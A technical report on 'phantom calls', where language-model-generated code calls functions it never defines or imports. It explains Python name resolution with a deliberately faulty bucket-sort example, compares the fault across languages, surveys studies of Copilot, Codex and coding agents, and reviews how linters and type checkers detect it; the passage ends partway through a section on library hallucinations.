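# Phantom calls in generated code: functions that language models invoke but never define

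## What happens when a program calls a function that does not exist

Large language models sometimes write programs that rely on functions that don't exist. A function is a named piece of code that does one job. The lines that spell out the job are its definition, and a line elsewhere that uses its name to run it is a call. A phantom call is a call to a function that the program neither defines nor imports from another file or library, and that isn't supplied by the language or the environment the program runs in. In some languages, a program with a phantom call cannot be built, while in others it runs normally until it reaches the call and stops there.

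An early recorded case involves GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, gave Copilot descriptions of textbook algorithms. One was bucket sort, which divides a list into smaller lists called buckets, sorts each bucket and joins the results. Some of Copilot's programs tried to sort the buckets by calling a function for quicksort, another standard sorting method, but the code did not contain that function.

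The researchers wrote the descriptions in their own words to make Copilot less likely to reproduce a memorised solution, and gave the script files unrelated names so that the filename could not serve as a hint. They submitted each description three times and kept up to ten suggestions each time, for at most 30 per algorithm. Thirty days later they ran a second trial in the same way. To count as correct, a suggestion had to pass a set of unit tests (small automatic checks that run the code on known inputs) and use the algorithm in the description, so a program that sorted correctly by another method failed. Two of the researchers read the code to judge which algorithm it used.

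In the first trial, 85.71% of Copilot's bucket sorts were correct. In the second, 30 days later, none were, and some of the programs called a quicksort function that did not exist. The missing function explains at most part of the drop. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues do not report how many programs called it or how many failures it caused. Other algorithms also fell to zero over the same 30 days, bubble sort from 100% correct, merge sort from 33.34% and radix sort from 10%, and the researchers mention no missing function in any of those. They attribute Copilot's inconsistency to the randomness of language models and perhaps to updates of the product. Copilot could sometimes write quicksort correctly, and did so in 16.67% of its suggestions in both trials when the researchers asked for it directly.

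Elsewhere in the study, calling a helper function, one that does part of another function's work, did no harm. One exercise from a Python course asked for three functions about birthdays. Copilot tried to do everything in one function, and all 50 of its suggestions failed. The researchers then asked for the three functions one at a time, in a single file, accepting the first suggestion at each step. Some of the suggestions for the last function, `contains_unique_day`, called the first, `unique_day`, as a helper. These calls looked no different from the bucket sort's call to quicksort, but the file already contained a definition of `unique_day`.

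For a task on tree structures, Copilot also did the reverse and wrote extra functions that the main function never used. The researchers called this bad practice, but defining a function without calling it does not stop a program.

### A bucket sort with its quicksort missing

The following made-up Python program has the same fault. It sorts numbers that are at least 0 and less than 1. The line numbers are not part of the code.

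```
 1  def bucket_sort(numbers):
 2      buckets = [[] for _ in range(10)]
 3      for x in numbers:
 4          buckets[int(x * 10)].append(x)
 5      result = []
 6      for bucket in buckets:
 7          if len(bucket) > 1:
 8              bucket = quicksort(bucket)
 9          result.extend(bucket)
10      return result
11
12  print(bucket_sort([]))
13  print(bucket_sort([0.91, 0.07, 0.42]))
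14  print(bucket_sort([0.45, 0.07, 0.42]))
```

Python checks the grammar of the whole file before running any of it. This file passes. Line 8 is a well-formed call, and the grammar check does not cover whether `quicksort` is defined.

Python then executes the file from the top. Line 1 begins a function definition. According to *7.6 Function definitions* in the Python documentation, executing a definition attaches the name to the function, but the body runs only when something calls the function. So lines 2 to 10 do not run yet, and the phantom call among them has no effect.

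Line 12 calls `bucket_sort` with an empty list. Line 2 makes ten empty buckets, the loop on lines 3 and 4 has nothing to distribute, and the test on line 7 fails for every bucket, so line 8 never runs. The program prints an empty list, which is correct.

Line 13 is perhaps more worrying, because its list is out of order and needs sorting. The three numbers go into separate buckets (9, 0 and 4). No bucket needs sorting, so line 8 again never runs, and the program prints 0.07, 0.42, 0.91, which is again correct. The program would pass a set of tests made up of lists like these two.

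On line 14, 0.45 and 0.42 both land in bucket 4. The loop on line 6 adds 0.07 from bucket 0 to the result, passes three empty buckets, and reaches bucket 4, which holds two numbers. Line 8 now runs for the first time. To carry out the call, Python first has to find what the name `quicksort` refers to.

This step is name resolution. The Python documentation's *4. Execution model* lists the constructs that can give a name a meaning, or "bind" it: function and class definitions, import statements, the parameters of a function, assignments, and a few others. Each binding has a scope, the region of the program in which the name is visible, and Python takes the meaning from the nearest scope that has one. For `quicksort` the search goes like this:

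1. The body of `bucket_sort` binds `numbers`, `buckets`, `x`, `result` and `bucket`, but not `quicksort`.
2. The top level of the file binds `bucket_sort`. It has no definition of `quicksort` and no import that would bring one in.
3. Last come the built-in functions, which Python supplies without any import. The program already uses several of them (`print`, `range`, `int`, `len`). Python also has a built-in called `sorted`, which would have done the job on line 8. It has none called `quicksort`.

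With nowhere left to search, Python raises an error:

```
NameError: name 'quicksort' is not defined
```

Nothing in the program handles the error, so the program ends. Python prints a traceback, a list of the calls that led to the failure, which here points to line 14 and then to line 8. The partly built result is lost, but the two lists the program had already printed remain. A program that writes files or sends payments could end with only some of the files written or payments sent.

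A program can also catch an error and continue. According to the Python documentation, a handler "cannot repair the cause of the error and retry the failing operation" except by running the faulty code again from the start. A handler that catches every kind of error and continues would leave the user with no sorted list and possibly no error message.

Python looks up a name like `quicksort` when the line containing it runs, not when the surrounding function is defined. The documentation illustrates this rule with a function that prints a variable `i`. The variable is 10 when Python defines the function and 42 when the program calls it, and the function prints 42. By the same rule, a programmer could repair the bucket sort without changing line 8, either by defining `quicksort` at line 11, below the function that needs it, or by importing it at the top of the file. Anyone who wants to find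 the fault without running the program therefore can't judge line 8 alone and has to check everything else that might supply the name.

A NameError can also have causes other than a missing function. Real Python, a tutorial site, lists the usual causes as a misspelled name, a forgotten import, and a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. If the program had contained a working quicksort under the name `quick_sort`, line 8 would have failed with the same kind of error. A count of NameErrors therefore includes undefined names of every kind, not just functions that nobody wrote.

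### The same fault in other languages

Languages differ in when they resolve names, and so in how much of a faulty program can run before anyone notices the error. Python is at the late end of this range.

Like Python, JavaScript looks up the function's name when execution reaches the call, and throws a ReferenceError if it doesn't find it. A JavaScript version of the bucket sort would handle the empty list and the list with one number per bucket, but fail on the third list.

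In Java and Rust, a compiler translates the source code into a runnable form before the program runs. It resolves the names in every function body, including code that no input would ever reach. A single phantom call makes the compiler report an error and produce no program, so even the empty list, which worked in Python, no longer works. This is usually better for the programmer, because the error appears within seconds regardless of the input.

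C is unusual because it splits the work between two tools, a compiler and a linker. The compiler translates each source file separately. To translate a call, it needs only a declaration, which gives the function's name and the types of its inputs and output. The function's body may be in another file. The linker then joins the translated files and fills in the address of each function.

Early C did not even require a function to be declared. If a program called an undeclared function, the compiler treated it as defined elsewhere and returning an integer, a rule known as implicit declaration. A C bucket sort that called a phantom quicksort would therefore compile, perhaps with a warning, and fail only when the linker could not find the function's body and reported an "undefined reference". The 1999 revision of the C standard dropped the rule, but compilers continued to accept such calls for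 decades because so much old code relied on them. The two main open-source compilers, Clang and GCC, made them an error by default in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

If a program correctly declares `quicksort` but never defines it, even a strict compiler accepts the call, and the error again appears only at linking. A static library in C is a collection of compiled files that have not yet been linked, so a phantom call inside one can go unnoticed until someone else builds a program that uses that part of the library.

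| Language | When the fault appears | Typical message | Does the empty list still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | When the call runs | `NameError: name 'quicksort' is not defined` | Yes |
| JavaScript | When the call runs | `ReferenceError: quicksort is not defined` | Yes |
| Java | At compilation | `cannot find symbol` | No, there is no program to run |
| Rust | At compilation | `cannot find function 'quicksort' in this scope` | No, there is no program to run |
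| C, no declaration, current compilers | At compilation | `implicit declaration of function 'quicksort'` | No, there is no program to run |
| C, older compilers, or a declaration without a body | At linking | `undefined reference to 'quicksort'` | No, there is no program to run |

### Early warnings, and the lack of a name

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had reported the problem a year before the Copilot study, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The paper introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub and whose production version powered Copilot. It also introduced a test of 164 short Python problems, of which Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each. In their section on limitations, they report that Codex can call functions, and use variables and attributes, that are "undefined or outside the scope of the codebase." They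 describe the fault clearly, but they group phantom calls with other undefined names and give no rate.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) repeats the warning and adds to it. It reports that Codex often recommends functions, variables and attributes that exist neither in the user's code nor in the libraries that code uses, and that it is "not uncommon" for Codex to recommend library modules that neither it nor the user has imported. Neither paper gives a more precise frequency. The two should probably count as one observation, because the second describes the same evaluation at greater length and its five authors all worked on the first. The evaluation was qualitative, and a human expert had to put considerable effort into interpreting and classifying the outputs, which may be why it produced no number.

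Consistent with the bucket sort case, Khlaaf and colleagues found that Codex did best on problems that fit within one function or one module. They also remarked that it sometimes wrote simple helper functions of its own, which suggests that doing so was notable for a model of that generation. They list Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby as the languages that made up most of its training code. Of the four, only TypeScript has a compiler that checks names before the program runs. In the other three, a phantom call causes no error until its line runs.

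The Codex paper contains a near-example of a phantom call. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues placed faulty solutions to other problems before the task to test whether Codex would then write worse code, and it did. A sample prompt in the appendix includes a function that should list the prime numbers below a limit and that ends by calling `is_prime`, which the printed sample never defines. Python would not reach a NameError, however, because the same line also has a syntax error, an `if` without the `else` that Python requires there. Python's initial syntax check would reject the whole file, including any working functions.

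Researchers have not settled on a name for this problem. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues describe the missing quicksort but don't label the error. Chen and colleagues write of invoking what is undefined or out of scope. *CodeEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests code models on 24 categories of Python programming, uses Python's own term, NameError, for one type of failure and explains it as an "undefined reference", a phrase C programmers know from the linker. This report uses "phantom call" for convenience. The term is narrower than most of the categories in the literature, since an error count like *CodeEval*'s includes misspelled variables as well as calls to undefined functions.

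## Why a model writes the call but not the function

A language model writes a program from beginning to end, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software running the model then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In ordinary generation, earlier tokens don't change.

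A model writing the bucket sort from the previous section would reach the phantom call roughly like this:

1. It has written the first seven lines and the start of line 8, `bucket = `. Several continuations would make sense. `sorted(bucket)` is one. `quicksort(bucket)` is another, since bucket sort needs some second method for the buckets, and programmers often put such a method in a function of its own.
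2. The software picks `quicksort`. Nothing checks whether the function exists. The definition could still follow further down the file, so at this point the program is unfinished rather than wrong.
3. The name is now part of the text that the model continues. The model closes the bracket, adds the bucket to the result and writes `return result`. The function looks complete.

The call to `quicksort` is a phantom call unless the model goes on to define the function. After `return result`, the model could end its answer or just show how to use `bucket_sort`. Even if it starts defining `quicksort`, it has to finish before it reaches any length limit, and the tool that passes the answer to the user has to keep the second function.

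The model could also define the helper, `quicksort`, before writing the code that calls it. But then it has to start the definition when only the task description suggests that the program will need it.

How generation works explains all this, but not which of these conditions fails most often, and none of the studies below measured that directly.

### One function at a time

In at least one case, the tool was the cause. For *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, Nguyen and Nadi (2022) gave Copilot 33 questions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises and automatic tests, each in Python, Java, JavaScript and C. They kept the first complete function Copilot suggested each time, 132 in all, and ran the site's tests on them.

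One question asks for the length of the longest increasing path through a grid of numbers. A simple solution runs a depth-first search from every cell, which means following one path as far as it goes before trying another. Copilot's Python, JavaScript and Java answers all did this by calling a helper, `dfs`, but only the Java answer contained it. The Java answer passed all 138 tests. The Python and JavaScript answers failed at runtime and passed none. (The C answer did not compile, because of an undefined variable.)

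Copilot's team confirmed to Nguyen and Nadi that suggestions should not implement helper functions. So the working Java answer, not the two broken ones, departed from Copilot's intended behavior.

This is good evidence that a product limit can cause the fault, since it comes from the people who built the product, but it covers only one question. Of the 33 answers in each language, 11 in JavaScript and 5 in Python ended in runtime errors of some kind, and Nguyen and Nadi do not report how many of those involved a missing helper. The limit also did not always hold, since the Java answer got past it and Moradi Dakhel and colleagues saw Copilot write extra functions that nothing called.

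GitHub even advertised Copilot with a phantom call. In October 2022, its product page, *Your AI pair programmer*, showed eight suggestions for `max_sum_slice`, a function that looks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The last suggestion handles lists of zero, one or two items directly and passes longer lists to `max_sum_slice_helper`, but ends without defining that helper. As with the bucket sort, the code would run without an error on short inputs.

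A call to a missing helper need not be a mistake if the programmer notices that the helper is missing and then asks the model for it. GitHub advised users to divide their code into small functions, and the birthday exercise in the previous section worked this way, one function after another.

A cap on the length of the answer can have the same effect. In *Exploring Language Model's Code Generation Ability with Auxiliary Functions*, for example, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2024) stopped every answer at 512 tokens, perhaps fifty lines of Python, or earlier if the model began a new top-level function. A program that calls its helper on line 30 and would have defined it on line 60 loses the definition under such a cap. Any estimate of how many phantom calls arise this way would be a guess, because the cap has to fall between the call and the definition. A cap that falls inside the helper leaves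 a half-written function, which is a different fault.

### Functions the model cannot see

Exercises like LeetCode's need only one file, but most real functions depend on others in different files of the project. If the model has no access to those files, it has to guess what they contain.

*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 230 tasks from real Python projects and six models that are now old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo down to a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters. Each model wrote ten answers per task. People then classified every fault they found in the answers that failed the tests.

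The category closest to phantom calls is "dependency conflicts", where the code relies on something that it neither defines nor imports. These made up 11.26% of all faults. The category also includes variables and attributes, so functions alone account for a smaller, unknown share. The figure is a percentage of faults, not of programs that contain such a fault.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correct code calls `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`, a function from the project. PanGu-α, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, instead called `generate_default_schema`, which does not exist in the project. The researchers attribute such errors to the models' lack of access to the whole project. They list three other possible causes of hallucinations in general: poor training data, misread requirements and gaps in knowledge. They support all four with examples but did not test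 them separately.

The researchers also ran a small pilot that bears on the question of access. They first gave the models only the description and first line of each function, then added ten snippets from the project. All six models did slightly better with the snippets. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 10.40% of tasks correct to 14.78%. When the researchers traced that model's errors individually, the snippets had resolved only about 8% of its conflicts with the project, and it now failed about 30% of the tasks it had previously got right. I would call this weak support for the explanation. The method picked snippets that shared words with the task description, and these might not include the function the model had to call.

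Corso, Mariani and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that dependencies matter in *Generating Java Methods*. In June 2023 they removed the bodies of 100 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from open-source projects and had four assistants write them again. They chose methods added in 2023, so the assistants were unlikely to have seen them in training. An answer counted as correct if it passed the project's tests and two researchers judged that it behaved like the original.

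| Assistant | Correct, no dependencies | Correct, calls methods in the same class | Correct, calls methods in other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Bard | 25% | 29% | 4% |
| Tabnine | 10% | 18% | 11% |

Corso and colleagues found that the assistants did no worse when a method called others in the same class, which the assistants had access to, but did worse when it called methods in other classes. This is expected for ChatGPT and Bard, because the researchers gave them only the class in question. Copilot and Tabnine ran inside an editor and could draw on more of the project, so the researchers were surprised that these two also did badly.

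It is unclear how much of the drop is due to phantom calls. All 20 of Copilot's methods without dependencies compiled, but 23 of the 52 that depended on other classes did not, and the other assistants show the same pattern. Java's compiler rejects undefined names, so missing methods are an obvious possible cause. However, the researchers describe the uncompilable answers as having syntax problems, such as misplaced symbols. They also count Bard's call to `value()` on a class that has no such method among the answers that failed tests, although a compiler should have rejected it. Methods that depend on other classes may also be harder to write.

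### Names that ought to exist

The missing names in these examples resemble real ones. The class that Bard got wrong does have a method `getValue()`, and `generate_default_schema` is a shortened form of the real function's name.

*LAUREL* (Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how a model can come up with the name of an undefined function. The paper's tool, Laurel, works with Dafny, a language in which programmers write proofs about their code and a verifier checks them. When a proof fails, Laurel prompts GPT-4o to write an assertion, an intermediate fact that helps the verifier complete the proof. The prompt includes similar assertions from the same project.

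In one proof about arithmetic, the missing assertion had to call `inferArith2`. Nothing else in the proof mentioned that function, though one of the examples in the prompt called a related one, `inferContainsAnyAll`. GPT-4o wrote an assertion with the right kind of arguments, but it left off the final `2` and called `inferArith`. The project has no function by that name. It defines `inferArith1` for operations on one value and `inferArith2` for operations on two.

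Mugnier and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o picked up the naming scheme from the example. This fits the case well, but it is an interpretation, which could be tested by removing the example from the prompt, or changing its naming style, and seeing whether the invented name changes too. They also report that functions missing from the context were one of the two most common sources of the failures in the sample they read.

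The other common source was repetition of a function's name. One proof mentioned a function `Flatten` nine times, and GPT-4o then put `Flatten` into every assertion it wrote, whether or not it belonged there. Including the whole source file in the prompt did not solve the problem, because in early trials the extra material often confused the model.

### Helpers that the model can see

Lee and colleagues built a test, HumanExtension, that comes close to testing whether phantom calls would disappear if the model were always given the right function. It has 151 pairs of Python functions in which the first is useful for writing the second. For example, `has_close_elements` checks a list for numbers that are close together, and `has_close_elements_in_array` does something similar for an array. The researchers tested 17 models from 2022 and 2023, with up to 34 billion parameters.

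Every model did better with the helper in the prompt. The largest CodeLlama model for Python solved 32% of the problems without it and 66% with it. In another condition, the model had to write the helper from a given name and description before writing the main function. This raised the same model's score to 43%, and 14 of the 17 models improved. Writing the helper first therefore often improves results, at least when someone else has decided which helper to write.

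But no model called the helper in more than 40% of its answers, while 147 of the 151 human solutions did. The models' other answers tended to repeat the helper's logic, and they were less likely to be correct than the answers that called it.

Details that don't affect how the code runs changed the models' performance. Scores fell when the researchers gave the helper an unrelated name, and fell further when they deleted its description. In a version with nine helpers, only one of them relevant, models called the relevant one most often when it came last, just before the function they had to write. Lee and colleagues suspect that related functions usually sit next to each other in Python files and that the models learned this from their training data, but they did not check that data.

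HumanExtension shows what determines whether a model writes a call, though it does not count phantom calls, and a model that rewrites a helper's logic instead of calling it avoids them. Name resolution either finds a definition or doesn't, but for a model, a definition in the context is one of several influences on the next token, along with the definition's position and wording. A model can therefore fail to call a function that is defined, and presumably a strong enough expectation can lead it to call one that isn't.

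### Training on files cut in two

One cause that has been tested in a proper experiment is the way developers prepare training data. Models train on sequences of a fixed length, so developers usually join all the files end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, ignoring where each file begins or ends. A cut can separate a definition or an import from the code that uses it. The model trains on the two pieces separately, so the second looks like a program that uses names it never defines or imports.

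In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) suspected that models learn to imitate such pieces. They trained code models with 7 billion parameters, some with the standard method and others with an alternative that packs whole files into sequences and cuts only files too long to fit. Then they measured how many of the generated programs contained at least one undefined name.

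The share fell from 5.10% to 2.41% on HumanEval, the set of 164 problems from the Codex paper, and from 9.52% to 3.97% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The two methods used the same kind of model and training data, so the packing very likely caused the drop. These figures cover undefined names of every kind, including variables and modules, and nobody has separated out the functions. The remaining 2.41% and 3.97% must have some other explanation, or come from the files that were still too long.

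Ding and colleagues also give a simple mathematical argument. Suppose a sequence starts with a random 0 or 1, and each later symbol matches the first with probability *p* (more than a half) and is the opposite otherwise. The first symbol represents a definition. A model trained on whole sequences can reach the lowest possible average error on each later symbol, which is −*p* log *p* − (1−*p*) log(1−*p*). A model trained with the first symbol cut off does worse at every later position, even with unlimited data, because it never learns that the later symbols depend on the first. The gap shrinks further along the sequence because the accumulated later symbols make up for the missing one. Real code is far more complicated, and the researchers offer the argument only as an aid to intuition.

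### Coding agents in 2026

Copilot now does more than suggest functions. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) lists it with Claude Code and Cursor as a coding agent, a system that can break a goal into parts, use tools such as compilers and search engines, run code and revise what it has written. These abilities remove some of the causes above and weaken others.

The rule against helper functions does not apply to an agent that writes whole files, but it can still apply wherever a tool requests a single function and discards the rest. Answer length is still limited, but an agent that reaches the limit can continue in its next step. The model inside an agent still typically writes from left to right, so it can still write a call before the function exists, but it can edit the file afterwards.

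An agent can search a project for files it hasn't seen, but it doesn't always do so before it writes. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a framework in which a language model works on a software project by issuing commands and edits. In 9,595 of the 120,801 actions, the agent assumed that something existed when it did not. The largest group of errors involved wrong files or paths. Missing functions, classes and similar names accounted for 17.48% of the mistaken actions, or about 1.4% of all actions, and missing imports or packages for another 24.45%. Many of these errors occurred in commands and scripts that the agent ran along the way, so the figures do not give a rate of phantom calls in finished code. They also do not describe the newest models.

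Models also write plausible but wrong names. In one example from Shan and colleagues, the agent tried to import `env` from a module that exports only `Env`.

An agent at least gets an error message when this happens. When it recovered, it typically needed three steps to get the command right. In 30.3% of the episodes the researchers traced, the agent never retried the command.

As with the bucket sort, though, the message appears only if the agent's trial runs happen to reach the faulty line.

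## Finding missing functions without running the code

Static analysis tools read a program without running it, so they can find a phantom call on a line that no test reaches. Java and Rust compilers do this analysis automatically, but Python users rely on separate linters, which report likely mistakes, and type checkers, which also work out what kind of value each expression produces.

### The check, step by step

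For a call like `quicksort(bucket)`, the check goes like this:

1. Parse the file into a syntax tree, which represents the program as parts inside parts. A function contains a loop, the loop contains an assignment, and the assignment contains a call. A file with a syntax error has no tree, and the check stops here.
2. Go through the tree and record the names that each scope binds: the functions and classes it defines, its imports, its parameters, and the variables it assigns, including loop variables.
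3. Go through the tree again and collect every call that refers to its function by a plain name.
4. For each of these calls, list the names visible from that point. They come from the scope that contains the call, from any functions around it, from the top level of the file and from Python's built-ins.
5. Report the call if its name is not on the list.

Steps 2 and 3 need separate passes because Python lets a function call another one that appears further down the file.

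The check amounts to a set difference. Let *C* be the set of calls by plain name. For a call *c*, let *D*, *I*, *P* and *A* be the definitions, imports, parameters and assignments visible from it, and let *B* be the built-ins. Then

*V*(*c*) = *D* ∪ *I* ∪ *P* ∪ *A* ∪ *B*

phantom calls = { *c* ∈ *C* : name(*c*) ∉ *V*(*c*) }

Defined names have to be subtracted from called names separately for each scope, because a single list for the whole file can hide missing functions. Suppose the bucket sort's file also contained a function `sort_with(quicksort, items)`, which takes a sorting function as its first parameter. A single list would include `quicksort`, so the check would miss the fault on line 8, even though the parameter is visible only inside `sort_with`. Similarly, if a class defines `quicksort` as a method, its other methods have to call it through an object, usually as `self.quicksort(bucket)`.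 A plain `quicksort(bucket)` raises a NameError, but a single list would count the name as defined.

### The bucket sort by hand

The faulty bucket sort from the first section contains twelve calls. Lines 8 and 9 have one each, and in slightly simplified form their syntax trees look like this:

```
line 8    Assign
            target:    Name bucket
            value:     Call
                         function:  Name quicksort
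                         argument:  Name bucket

line 9    Call
            function:  Attribute extend
                         of:  Name result
            argument:  Name bucket
```

On line 8 the function is a plain name. On line 9 it is an attribute, something Python looks up on the object `result`. Line 4 has another call of this kind, to `append`. Step 3 leaves both out, and the other ten calls use six names:

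| Name called | Lines | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| `range` | 2 | Built-in |
| `int` | 4 | Built-in |
| `len` | 7 | Built-in |
| `quicksort` | 8 | Nothing |
| `print` | 12, 13, 14 | Built-in |
| `bucket_sort` | 12, 13, 14 | Definition on line 1 |

For the call on line 8, the sets are:

- *D* = {`bucket_sort`}
- *I* = ∅
- *P* = {`numbers`}
- *A* = {`buckets`, `x`, `result`, `bucket`}
- *B* = {`print`, `range`, `int`, `len`, `sorted`, …}

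None of them contains `quicksort`, so the check reports line 8. It would report that line even if the file ended at line 13, in which case every run of the program would print the right answer.

### False alarms

The subtraction is only as accurate as the list of visible names, and some names reach a program in ways its syntax tree doesn't show.

The most familiar case is the star import. The line `from sorting import *` imports all the public names of a module called `sorting` without listing them. If the bucket sort began with that line, whether its call to `quicksort` was valid would depend on the contents of `sorting`. The linter Pyflakes examines each file's syntax tree on its own, so it cannot check the module. It instead issues a different warning, `ImportStarUsage`, in place of `UndefinedName`, as shown in the source code excerpted in Snyk's *How to use the pyflakes.messages.UndefinedName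 function in pyflakes*. The newer linter Ruff has adopted the rule, and Astral's *undefined-local-with-import-star-usage (F405)* describes such names as ones that "might be undefined". This is a sensible compromise for a programmer, but an evaluation that counts only `UndefinedName` warnings would miss every phantom call in a file that starts with a star import.

A program can also create names while it runs. After `globals()["quicksort"] = sorted`, the call on line 8 works, but the tree contains no definition, import or ordinary assignment of `quicksort`. Sometimes another program supplies the names. In *mark specific variables as known*, Jonas asked about a script whose interpreter set global variables for it. The linter Pylint reported errors throughout the script, and adding the names through `globals()` did not help. The suggested fix was to list them in Pylint's `additional-builtins`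 option, which in effect adds them to *B*.

For generated code, the surrounding project is probably the biggest source of false alarms. Copilot's `contains_unique_day`, from the birthday exercise in the first section, called a helper that was already in the file. If an evaluator had checked the new function alone, this correct call would have looked like a phantom call. Checking the generated code inside its file is safer, and an evaluator can also subtract the warnings that the surrounding code produced before the new code was added.

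### Calls that the check misses

The subtraction doesn't account for the order in which statements run. If a programmer repaired the bucket sort by adding `quicksort` at line 15, below the last call, the check would find a definition and report nothing. The program would still fail on line 14, because Python would not yet have reached the definition. The check also misses the error when the definition sits inside an `if` whose condition is false.

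In the Pyflakes bug report *False positive undefined name, which is defined in branch*, afg984 gave two short loops. The first adds to a variable `j` when the loop counter is divisible by 3 and otherwise sets `j` to 0. The second does the same thing with the branches written in the opposite order. Pyflakes warned about an undefined `j` only in the first loop, because it ignores the conditions and reads the branches from top to bottom. The warning was correct, although afg984 called it a false alarm, because both loops crash on the first pass, when the counter is 0 and `j` does not exist yet. Pyflakes should have warned about the second loop too.

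Pyflakes also deliberately does not report an undefined name inside a `try` block that handles `NameError`, according to the code that Snyk excerpts. Programmers use such blocks to test whether a name exists, so the omission is reasonable, but it means Pyflakes also misses a phantom call inside one.

The largest gap is in the calls that step 3 leaves out. Suppose line 8 read `bucket.quicksort()`. Python's lists have no such method, so the program would fail on the same input as before, but with an AttributeError. To catch this, a tool needs type inference to determine that `bucket` is a list. It could infer from line 2 that `buckets` is a list of lists, and from the loop on line 6, which takes the items of `buckets` one by one, that `bucket` is a list. It could then search the methods of lists for `quicksort` and find nothing.

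Checking for missing functions without running the code often fails. If `bucket_sort` called `numbers.quicksort()`, nothing inside the function would determine the type of `numbers`, since callers can pass in any object. A tool would then have to either give a warning that may be false or give no warning at all.

### Pyflakes, Pylint, mypy and Pyright

The usual Python linters, Pyflakes and Pylint, and the usual type checkers, mypy and Pyright, can all detect a plain undefined name. They differ mainly in what else they check.

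| Fault | Pyflakes | Pylint | mypy | Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `quicksort(x)`, defined nowhere | `UndefinedName` | `undefined-variable` | `name-defined` | `reportUndefinedVariable` |
| `from os import quicksort` | Not checked | `no-name-in-module` | `attr-defined` | `reportAttributeAccessIssue` |
| `bucket.quicksort()` on a list | Not checked | `no-member` | `attr-defined` | `reportAttributeAccessIssue` |
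| Import of a module that isn't there | Not checked | `import-error` | `import-not-found` | `reportMissingImports` |

Pyflakes is designed to be the narrowest of the four tools. Its developers promise that it will "try very, very hard to never emit false positives", and they accept that it can check fewer things because it reads one file at a time. This limit matters little for a plain phantom call, since the evidence is usually in the file.

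Pylint also checks whether modules and objects have the members that a program uses. Much of Python's scientific software is compiled C code, though, which leaves Pylint no source to read. In that case it issues a weaker message, `c-extension-no-member`, to report that static analysis is impossible and suggest inspecting the live objects at run time. Another Pylint rule, `not-callable`, covers names that exist but cannot be called. For example, a program that set `quicksort = True` and then called `quicksort(bucket)` would pass the set-difference check but still crash.

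The example for `name-defined` in mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* contains a phantom call to `sort([3, 2, 4])`, which should have been a call to `sorted`. But by default mypy has long skipped the bodies of functions without type annotations, such as `bucket_sort`, so it may not warn about line 8 unless run with `--check-untyped-defs`. Pyright checks such functions by default and tries to infer the missing types.

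A type checker can also miss phantom calls that follow an earlier error. When mypy finds a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist, it reports the error once and gives the result the type `Any`, which permits every operation. It then accepts later calls on that result without a warning.

Pyright's `reportAttributeAccessIssue` rule covers several different faults. The Pyright migration guide for Pyrefly, another type checker, splits the rule into four, including `missing-attribute` for objects and `missing-module-attribute` for modules. Anyone counting invented library functions with Pyright has to separate these cases themselves.

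### One message for several faults

Pylint would report the missing quicksort function as "Undefined variable 'quicksort'". It uses the same wording for variables that were never assigned and modules that were never imported.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares two code models, so that developers can see what would get worse if they switched from one to the other. The tool has both models solve the same tasks ten times, then runs unit tests on the programs, checks them with Pylint and measures their speed and memory use. To match Pylint's messages to kinds of fault, the researchers ran it on a collection of flawed programs that people had already labelled. Missing imports and missing variable declarations produced the same messages, so the researchers merged them into one test, "Missing Declaration/Import", which would also cover phantom calls.

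The merged category produced some of the largest changes in the study. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the number of such faults rose by the equivalent of 51.64% of the number of tasks on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that need functions from 139 libraries. The rise was 10.73% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. From GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini, the number fell by 28.31% on BigCodeBench and 10.55% on HumanEval+, measured the same way. Abbassi and colleagues suggest that BigCodeBench's wide range of libraries explains the bigger rise there, which would point to missing imports, but the merged count cannot confirm this.

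It is also unclear how many of these faults caused failures. GPT-4o had more unresolved names than GPT-3.5-turbo on HumanEval+, yet 4.15% more of its programs were correct. Perhaps the tests did not run the affected lines, or the test files supplied the missing names, or GPT-4o improved enough on other tasks to make up for the failures.

The syntax tree could have helped separate some missing functions from missing modules. An undefined name directly before brackets, as in `quicksort(bucket)`, is something the program tries to call, while the `np` in `np.array(...)` is most likely a module. But no tool can always tell a missing definition from a missing import. If a program calls `quicksort` without defining or importing it, the code doesn't show which step the model left out.

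### Functions that a library doesn't have

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of static tools on generated code. It deals with library hallucinations, where code uses a function, argument or module that a library does not have. The code would work if that feature existed. In practice, the study counts four Python errors as hallucinations: AttributeError, ImportError, ModuleNotFoundError and TypeError. It leaves out NameError, which Python raises when code calls an undefined function, so a missing quicksort function would count as an error but not as a hallucination.

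The researchers used programs written by six models: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). All six are well behind the models of late 2026. The tasks came from three benchmarks that require libraries: DS-1000 (1,000 data science problems), ODEX (945 problems written in four human languages) and BigCodeBench.

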